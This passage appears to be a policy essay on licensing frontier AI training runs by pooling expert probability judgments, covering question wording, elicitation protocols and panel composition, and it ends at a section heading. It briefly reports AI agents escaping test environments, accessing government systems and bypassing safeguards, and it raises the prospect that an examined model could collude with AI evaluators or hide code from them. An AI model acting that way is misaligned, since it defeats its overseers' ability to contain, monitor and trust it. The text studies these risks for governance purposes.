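# Expert-Elicitation Decision Rules for Approving Frontier AI Training Runs

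## Licensing a training run by expert probability: the proposal and where it stands

Expert elicitation is a structured, documented procedure for obtaining probability judgments from specialists. Regulators use it when a decision depends on the chance of something that has happened rarely or never. In outline, before a company trains a very powerful AI system, a panel of specialists would state how likely the project is to end in catastrophe. An official would combine their answers by a formula, and the company could proceed only if the result did not exceed a limit. The formula and the limit would be set before anyone answers. The decision rule is the whole procedure, from the wording of the question to the final yes or no.

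### Why anyone would license a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, or sets it tasks and scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. A frontier run aims to match or exceed the most capable existing models, and can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Lawmakers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a regulator could require approval before the run starts, at several points during it, or both.

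Most safety checks today come shortly before a company releases a model. The argument for moving them earlier is that some dangers arise before release, too early for a release licence to prevent. A thief can copy an unreleased model, and companies use new models internally before releasing them. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence of faster development as a result. It believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Containment has already failed on a small scale. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by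 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

Requiring approval before a training run starts, however, means deciding without a model to test, so the evidence is scarcest when a refusal would protect people most.

No one can look up the probability either. Frontier runs so far have led to incidents but no catastrophe, and that record sets only a loose upper limit on the probability. Suppose 100 runs have ended without catastrophe and each carried the same unknown chance p. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds roughly 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3%. Ruling out values above 2% would take 149 clean runs. The assumption of an equal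 chance also understates the risk of a new run, because each new run is meant to produce a more capable model than those in the record.

Tests fill part of the gap by measuring capability, such as whether a model can find software vulnerabilities or help a novice through a laboratory protocol. To estimate the likelihood of harm, someone still has to judge whether a person will misuse the model or the model will act on its own, whether the safeguards will hold, and whether outsiders could contain the damage. The AI Security Institute believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for members of the House of Commons, notes continuing disagreement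 about what the risks are and how likely they are. Any probability a regulator requires will therefore have to come from judgment, and the judgments will differ widely.

### The chain of parts

A decision rule of this kind has eight parts, which come in this order:

1. Target question. The regulator words the question that the decision needs answered, such as the probability that this run leads to a defined catastrophe by a given date.
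2. Panel. Someone chooses the specialists.
3. Interview. A facilitator takes each specialist through the question and records a probability along with the reasoning behind it.
4. Seed questions. The specialists also answer questions from their own field whose true answers are known or soon will be. Their results indicate how far to trust their other probabilities.
5. Weights. The regulator gives more say to those who did well on the seed questions (performance weights), or the same say to everyone (equal weights).
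6. Pooling. A formula combines the separate probabilities into one.
7. Threshold. The regulator or the legislature sets the probability of the defined harm above which it refuses the run.
8. Decision. Comparing the pooled probability with the threshold yields approval, conditional approval or refusal.

In symbols, expert i states a probability p_i and has a weight w_i. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. The pooled probability is P and the limit is t. The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average:

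P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n

The regulator refuses the run if P is greater than t.

Five hypothetical experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and the limit t is 2%. With equal weights, each w_i is 0.2 and P is 7.22%, so the regulator refuses the run. The fifth expert alone contributes 6 of those 7.22 percentage points. Without that expert, the other four would average 1.53% and the regulator would approve the run. It would also approve the run if the rule used the median, the middle answer of the five, which is 1%. The experts' opinions are the same in each case, so the choice of members and formula decides the outcome. The regulator therefore has to settle both before seeing any answers.

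### Who has proposed something close to this

The most similar published plan is economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Abaluck criticizes rules that apply only after a model shows a dangerous capability, because the measured capability may be a poor proxy for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring. Forecasts could allow earlier action. Under his plan, a government agency or an outside body builds a set of forecasting programs on top of frontier AI models and gives them read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each program separately estimates the probability of specified disasters over one, three, six and twelve months if the laboratory carries on as planned. A rule chosen in advance combines the different risks into one figure,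 for example by taking the largest.

Laboratories above a certain size or capability would need authorisation for any training run or deployment whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. Exceeding it would most naturally trigger a pause and an extensive human audit. The pause could end once the forecast probability of disaster if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the level to later analysis, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

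Abaluck's proposal includes several links of the chain. Every forecast question would be as exact as a betting-market contract, specifying the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the geographical scope, and the causal role of the model. In the worked example, OpenAI deploys a future "GPT-7" before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The question is how likely it is that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a necessary or substantial cause. The condition is a deployment, so a regulator who wanted to license the training run would have to rewrite it. The programs would also forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, which would serve as the seed questions.

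The main difference is that the forecasters are AI models. Abaluck chooses them because they can update their estimates almost continuously, and because an agency can run them in a sealed environment that releases only the probabilities and a confidential record for the regulator, so that one laboratory's secrets do not leak to another. Abaluck concedes that the best human forecasters still do better than the models when given similar information. Until the models catch up, the plan would add superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The plan also has a weakness that a human panel does not, because the model under examination might collude with the models examining it or hide code from them. Abaluck suggests using several evaluators of different origin and not telling laboratories which ones, and admits that some concealment is probably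 unavoidable.

A forecast of what happens if work continues, whether made by people or machines, doesn't measure how much a refusal would help. If a competitor would train a similar model three months later, a run with a 7% risk may add much less than 7% to the world's total risk. Abaluck accepts that the comparison between acting and not acting is more relevant, but thinks the answers would depend too heavily on the details of each intervention. A licensing panel would also have to choose between forecasting the risk if work continues and comparing the risks with and without a refusal.

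Others have called for expert agreement without specifying how to establish it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. The first condition is an incomplete decision rule, because it doesn't specify whose views count, what "safely" means as a probability, or how much dissent a consensus allows. On the invented panel, three of the five members are under the 2% limit and two are over it, which few people would call a consensus either way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,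 propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, a condition that someone would have to judge.

During 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved from supporting control of releases towards supporting control of training. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government powers to stop or discourage a company from deploying a model with a serious chance of causing catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the scheme to aviation regulation and contrasts it with an OpenAI proposal from eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a deployment. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities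 so that risk prevention could keep up.

The November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further and lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. Government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The principles do not include an expert panel with a numerical limit, so the outline would give government the power that a licensing rule needs but does not specify the test for using it.

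In the essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build. He is right, but this is more an objection to badly worded questions than to asking experts for probabilities. A panel can estimate the probability of disaster for a particular run with specified safeguards, then estimate it again with better ones. If tighter containment lowers P from 7% to 1.5%, the regulator can make that containment a condition of approval.

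The politics are less encouraging. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the legislative proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, so at least one company already postpones such work on its own authority.

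### The law at the end of 2026

No known jurisdiction licenses training runs based on an expert panel's probability estimate. The European Union has an expert panel but no licensing requirement, California has disclosure rules, the United States government relies on voluntary commitments, and in Britain a parliamentary committee is asking for powers that do not yet exist.

The European case comes closest in form. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The experts took up their posts in June 2026. They can issue a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk. An alert must give facts and reasons but need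 not include a probability, and there is no limit to compare one against. The panel cannot halt anything, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert. If it chooses to act, it can demand documents, evaluate the model and, on finding serious grounds, require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, but they do not need permission to train.

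The panel's work so far has been investigative. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, including every instance in which a model had breached containment. At their meeting on 23 November, they were still scoping their initial work on cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. This work is useful for an elicitation, and the members could possibly be interviewed for one, but it falls short of a verdict on a planned run.

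California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A drafter of target questions could borrow much of that wording. The law requires disclosure but gives the state no veto over training. Large developers must publish their framework for managing such risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as an answer to the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

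Federal instruments are voluntary. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before their public release. It was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies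 over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Given that preference, the administration is unlikely to create a licence soon, whatever the merits of the method.

Britain has the most direct official discussion of the missing parts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It relies on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of access to new models before release, or of any action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps. The first is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds, so in the notation above it has no t and only half a target question. Another gap, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of powers to restrict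 or halt deployment. Training comes under a separate gap, about weak controls on what companies do with models before release.

On the first gap, the committee said that a Government answerable to Parliament and advised by research institutions must decide which risks society accepts. Under that arrangement, a panel would supply the p_i and ministers would set t, so the experts would have no say over how much danger is tolerable. These are recommendations, and the government has so far gone no further than principles. Byrne recorded Burnham setting out four principles on 30 November: human control, transparency, independent verification and a focus on AI for good. The third would let independent experts check how developers manage their risks, possibly from inside the laboratories, but it would not require developers to delay a training run until the experts report.

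## Wording the question and interviewing the experts

The regulator has to settle the wording of the question before choosing weights or formulas. If an official asks five specialists only how likely a training run is to end in catastrophe, one may picture a cyberattack that shuts hospitals for a week, and another human extinction. One may count harm up to the end of next year, and another up to the end of the century. On the invented panel, the highest answer is 3,000 times the lowest, and part of that gap could come from people answering different questions. An average of such answers doesn't estimate the probability of any specific event.

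### What the question must fix

Abaluck's five-component template deals with the risk of a biological attack from releasing a model. The table below adapts it to the risk of loss of control from a training run, where loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it. The last row is new, and is meant for a regulator that wants to know what refusing the run would achieve.

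| Component | Entry for a training run |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | The company starts run R by 1 March 2027, uses at most 10^27 operations, keeps every containment, monitoring and security measure in its filed plan, and uses the model internally only as that plan allows |
| Outcome and severity | An AI system acts against its operators' instructions, they try to stop it and fail, and at least a million people die as a result |
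| Time horizon | By 1 March 2029 |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The model from run R, a saved copy of it, or a system that it built was a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor |
| Alternative | The regulator refuses run R and all other developers carry on as planned |

Safeguards need the most exact wording. Abaluck's example names the missing measures: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk queries, and restricting access by tier. If the question mentioned only "appropriate safeguards", each expert would imagine a different set, and the company could later weaken its precautions while still meeting the conditions the panel had assessed.

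The outcome in the table covers loss of control but not misuse, such as a thief using a stolen model that obeys him to attack a power grid. The regulator would need a second question about misuse and a rule for combining the two answers. Abaluck offers taking the larger answer as one possibility, but this can approve a training run whose combined risk exceeds the limit. If the panel gives 1.5% for loss of control and 1.5% for misuse, both are under the 2% limit, but the chance of at least one is close to 3% unless the two tend to occur together.

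Abaluck accepts a model as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it or if it contributed substantially. The first standard is stricter, and the two can give opposite answers when companies are racing each other. Suppose two companies' models escape in the same month and each would have caused the disaster alone. Both contributed substantially, but neither meets the stricter standard. If a regulator used only that standard, each company could argue that the other's model would have caused the disaster anyway.

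For the last row, the experts also have to estimate the probability of loss of control if the run is refused. They cannot reuse the first question unchanged, because its causal clause names a model that would then not exist. Both questions therefore have to cover loss of control of any frontier model. If the panel's estimates are 9% with the run and 7.5% without it, the run adds 1.5 percentage points. The regulator has to say beforehand whether the 2% limit applies to this increase, which is below it, or to the 9% total, which is far above it.

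### Before training, at a checkpoint, or before internal use

Before training starts, the experts have the company's plan, test results from earlier models and forecasts of how capability grows with scale. Their probability has to average over all the models the run might produce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the run produces a model able to defeat its containment, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with such a model and 0.1% with any other. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2.09%, just over the limit. Some weeks into the run, good tests on a saved copy of the model would show which kind is emerging, and the same experts would then answer 20% or 0.1%.

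The probability estimated before training also depends on what will happen at that checkpoint. If a review would catch nine out of ten dangerous models in time and end the run, the overall probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 20% + 0.09% = 0.29%, and the regulator can approve the start. The conditioning event therefore has to specify whether there will be a review and who can end the run. Otherwise, two experts with identical views of the technology could give estimates that differ sevenfold because only one of them assumed a review.

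Before internal use, the model exists and people can test it at length. The risk now depends mainly on what the company will let it do, such as write code for the next training run, hold passwords or work unattended. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would fall at this stage. The experts should no longer count any danger from the training itself, because it has passed. If the panel gives the same figure as it did earlier for the same deadline, the experts have become more worried, because part of the period has gone by without a disaster.

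### One direct question or a chain of steps

The official can put the whole question to the panel at once, or split the path to disaster into steps, ask about each, and multiply. For four steps A, B, C and D the correct formula is:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the four unconditional probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and they almost certainly aren't, because a model capable enough to complete the first step is likely to be good at the others.

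To see the size of the error, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model turns out far more capable than planned. If it does, each step has an 80% chance of happening; otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the steps are independent once the model's capability is known. Each step's overall chance is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

| Step | Asked on its own | Asked given the earlier steps |
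|---|---|---|
| A. The model becomes able to defeat its containment | 17% | 17% |
| B. It acts against its operators | 17% | 43% |
| C. Monitoring and security fail to stop it | 17% | 71% |
| D. Outsiders fail to contain it before a million people die | 17% | 79% |
| Product | 0.08% | 4.1% |

The conditional answers rise because each completed step is evidence that the model is the very capable kind. Assuming independence makes the risk look about fifty times smaller than it is, and turns a refusal into an approval. When there are alternative routes to the same disaster, assuming independence instead makes the risk look larger than it is. Two routes of 4% each give a total of 7.84% if they are independent, but only 4% if they would always succeed or fail together.

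The best-developed version of the stepwise approach for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the chance of each step in an attack, given that the previous step succeeded. This accounts for how each step depends on the one before, but the method treats some other quantities as unrelated. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but the model doesn't link the number of attackers to the success rate.

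Small steps are easier for experts to reason about, and they let the analyst see which step contributes most to the risk and where a safeguard would help. But Murray and colleagues also give reasons to stop splitting. Experts who judge a broad outcome, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, can draw on their sense of how such attempts usually go, whereas a list of specific methods will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms behind each small step, so that the product of their answers doesn't describe a coherent course of events.

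*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They doubted that more detailed models are worthwhile while the data are so poor, since a fine-grained model can give a false sense of accuracy. Several weak sources of evidence might together support an estimate to within an order of magnitude. The paper also notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten, and someone has to estimate each correlation or leave it out.

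The workshop's conclusion about missing scenarios is more damaging for a licensing rule. Any model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its total may be only a lower bound. A lower bound can still help a company choose between two safeguards. It can also justify a refusal if it already exceeds the limit, but it cannot justify an approval. Engineers' standard remedy is to add a "leak" term for all unlisted routes. If the chain above has a 4.1% chance and unlisted routes have 1%, the total is about 5.1%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

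A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its work, argued that experts would do better if they were shown the AI model's abilities and asked directly for the annual damage. In this view, experts who agree on every narrow fact may still disagree on the total, and the organisers' choice of risk model hides that disagreement. A chain of narrow questions can also miss the most important factors, such as more attackers adopting a method once it becomes profitable or defenders spending more as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently and would imagine still more varied scenarios when asked a broad one. It cited older studies that favour splitting up the question, but conceded that the gain might be lost when the separate estimates are combined. It has not tested the two approaches against each other on AI risk.

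The commenter's argument is stronger for a licensing decision, which depends on the total probability. But the steps are still useful as a check. If an expert's step estimates multiply to 0.1% and the same expert answers 5% to the direct question, the interviewer can ask whether the expert forgot a route, missed a correlation, or gave a number without thinking it through.

### IDEA, Delphi and the Sheffield method

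Once the wording is settled, someone has to interview the experts. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It runs as follows:

1. Investigate. Each expert receives the question and the background evidence, works alone, and gives a first private answer with reasons.
2. Discuss. The experts see one another's answers without names attached. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, in which people share evidence and find out whether they read the question in the same way.
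3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second private answer, changed or unchanged.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the second answers by a formula.

The IDEA protocol does not require experts to agree with each other. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to identify emerging issues in biology, the organisers sought agreement only on the meaning of terms and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to prevent peer pressure. The protocol's developers have also applied it to conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings other scientists would be able to replicate. This record is encouraging for the method, but because such predictions can be checked within months or years, it is only weak evidence of how well the method works for catastrophes.

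For an unknown quantity, such as the number of attacks next year, the protocol uses a question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

In the fourth part the experts choose their own level of confidence, and the analyst then adjusts everyone's interval to a common level. The usual adjustment stretches each side of the interval in proportion. Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 100 attacks, a high estimate of 1,500 and a best guess of 500, with 60% confidence, and the analyst wants a 90% interval. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which moves the upper end from 1,500 to 2,000 and the lower end from 100 to −100. This method works badly near the bottom of a scale, and here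 the analyst has to replace the negative value with zero.

The fourth part is also harder to interpret when the question concerns a single event. An analyst can eventually count the attacks and check whether the number fell inside the interval, but whether a catastrophe happens does not reveal how probable it was. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* asked for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the chance that a finding would replicate. A licensing panel could do the same, using the best estimates in the formula and the bounds to guide the discussion.

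IDEA descends from Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists Delphi's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In the classic form, the experts never meet. They answer a questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. This format makes it practical to consult hundreds of people and hard for a forceful personality to dominate. But no one can question a colleague directly, and a misreading of the questionnaire may survive every round.

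In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts first write down their own judgments privately, typically a median and quartiles. The facilitator displays the resulting distributions, and after discussion the group has to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so members can accept the result without giving up their own opinions.

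On the invented panel, the first expert (0.01%) and the fifth (30%) would have to agree on a single description of a reasonable onlooker's view. Their discussion might expose a bad argument on either side, but it might also favor whoever is willing to argue longest, and no one could recompute the result from the individual answers. IDEA is better suited to a decision rule fixed in advance, because such a rule needs a step that anyone can check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own nine-step procedure for expert judgment.

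### Overconfidence, anchoring and very small numbers

Experts tend to be overconfident, giving intervals that are too narrow. The four-part question was designed to reduce this. In 2010 Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published three studies in which 79 epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists predicted disease rates or animal populations. After adjustment, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time. That was better than earlier studies had found, and in two of the three studies the four-part question did better than a version with a fixed confidence level. The experts were still overconfident, though, and they had data on the quantities they were estimating, which vary from year to year.

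Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Asking experts for their lowest and highest values before their best guess reduces it, because they have to consider both ends of the range first. Collecting the first answers privately keeps the most senior person's number from anchoring the rest. In a licensing panel, the limit could also be an anchor. Experts who know that the regulator refuses runs above 2% may start from 2% and adjust up or down, even if they don't want to influence the decision.

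Very small probabilities are hard to state for the more basic reason that nobody has enough experience of one-in-10,000 disasters to tell them from one-in-1,000 disasters. A weather forecaster who says 30%, by contrast, gets feedback every few days. The usual slider, marked in whole percentages, makes the problem worse because an expert who believes 0.01% has to choose between 0%, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

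Interviewers have tried several other formats. They may ask for odds, such as 1 in 5,000, or for a frequency, such as how many of 10,000 similar runs would end in catastrophe. They may use a logarithmic scale, with each mark ten times the last and familiar risks written alongside. They may also offer the expert a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize for drawing the one red ball from an urn of 1,000, then change the number of balls until the expert has no preference. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues review, uses bands that span orders of magnitude instead of exact figures. Bands are easier to fill in honestly, but a band from 1% to 10% would not show whether the risk exceeds a 2% limit.

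The format of a probability question can change the answers a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction, it asked one group for a percentage and another for odds, with examples of rare events. The second group's median was several orders of magnitude lower. Format may affect experts less, and the survey doesn't show which format is more accurate, because no one knows the right answer. A regulator should still choose one format in advance and keep to it. Otherwise, a change in format could shift the estimates more than a change in safeguards would.

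The precision the rule needs depends on the limit. If the first expert on the invented panel changes their answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, the equally weighted average rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, but if the fifth goes from 30% to 20%, it falls by 2 points. With a limit of 2% and a linear pool, the interviewer should therefore spend the most time on the high answers. With a limit of one in a million, every expert would have to distinguish between probabilities so small that almost nobody can tell them apart.

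### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI has developed its method furthest in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models, each for one kind of attack by one kind of attacker. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The researchers first use crime statistics and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

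The questions describe an AI system's ability by its results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The answers form a curve relating test score to risk, so in principle an official can look up a new model's risk without reconvening the panel.

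The process takes a lot of the experts' time. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates with reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They did this twice, before and after a workshop where superforecasters led the discussion. SaferAI estimates that each scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight models, it used AI programs acting as experts.

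The team ran each expert's answers through the whole model before combining the results across experts, and this order can change the outcome considerably. Suppose there are two experts and four steps, and one expert gives a probability of 50% for every step while the other gives 10%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 6.25% and 0.01%, which average 3.13%. Averaging the two experts' answers at each step first gives 30% per step and a product of 0.81%. The same eight answers can therefore produce a result above or below a 2% limit, depending on the order.

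The experts differed widely in how they expressed uncertainty. The team expected experts to give wider intervals when they were far from the group's average, and measured this for each expert with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. One expert's value for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

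In a test of expert review described in the methodology paper, the team planted three false values among twelve probabilities that a specialist was checking, and the specialist disputed all three. The test covered only one reviewer and three errors, but a regulator could repeat it with little effort.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A licensing panel would have further reasons for caution. A licence is meant to prevent rare, enormous losses, but the method estimates average yearly damage. According to the methodology paper, it probably underestimates risks dominated by such losses, which should be modelled separately. SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach to loss of control, so the method has not yet produced a figure for the outcome in the table at the start of this section.

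### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did produce probabilities of catastrophe, from a much larger panel. They recruited 272 specialists in 37 countries and ran three online rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants rated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

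For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective precautions. In the later rounds, the experts saw the group's distribution and anonymous comments and could revise their answers. The format is sensible because it lets experts express uncertainty about the size of the harm, but a 100-point scale is too coarse for probabilities as small as one in 10,000.

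The experts estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changed, and a 21.0% chance for weapons and cyberattacks. Their average estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and the estimate for AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones fell by eight points to 9%. No estimate fell below 5%.

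These percentages are far above the limit of 2%, but this study defines "catastrophic" broadly. The top level begins at a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable harm in any of eight other areas, including privacy, democratic norms and the environment. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. American agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million in cost-benefit analysis, which would make a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. A bad enough year of computer crime could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The 12.8% figure for false information is hard to explain except through non-lethal harms.

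Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The level below ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level. They acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also point to forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition must explain some of the gap between those estimates and the study's, but it cannot explain all of it because the forecasters were also different people.

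A regulator could not use the 21.5% as P, because it covers all AI development over five years rather than a particular run, model or set of safeguards. The experts' answers also can't be separated into the risk of deaths and the risk of financial damage. Legislation can mix harms in the same way. California's definition of a catastrophe sets thresholds of 50 deaths, which is "substantial" on the study's scale, and a billion dollars of damage, which is "severe". A drafter who borrowed that wording would do better to ask about deaths and financial damage separately, with a limit for each.

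## Choosing the panel and correcting its biases

Each seat would matter much more on a licensing panel of five or ten than on Saeri and colleagues' panel of 272. If two groups of competent people reliably answer the same question differently, the official who divides the seats between them largely determines the result.

### How the mix of members decides the result

Suppose a share s of the members comes from a group whose estimates average a, and the rest from a group whose estimates average b. With equal weights, the pooled probability is:

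P = s·a + (1 − s)·b

It reaches the limit t when:

s = (t − b) / (a − b)

The best-known pair of groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If those medians stand in for the group averages and the limit is 2%, the panel's average reaches the limit when the specialists' share of seats is s = (2 − 0.38) / (3 − 0.38), or 62%. On a panel of ten, six specialists and four superforecasters average 1.95%, so the regulator approves the run. Replacing one superforecaster with a specialist raises the average to 2.21%, and the regulator refuses the run even though nobody's estimate has changed.

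The crossing point depends heavily on the question. When the organisers asked about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 12% among specialists and 2% among superforecasters. A single specialist on a panel of superforecasters would then push the average above 2%. Both groups would probably give lower numbers for one training run over two years, but the same formula would apply.

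### Four months of debate

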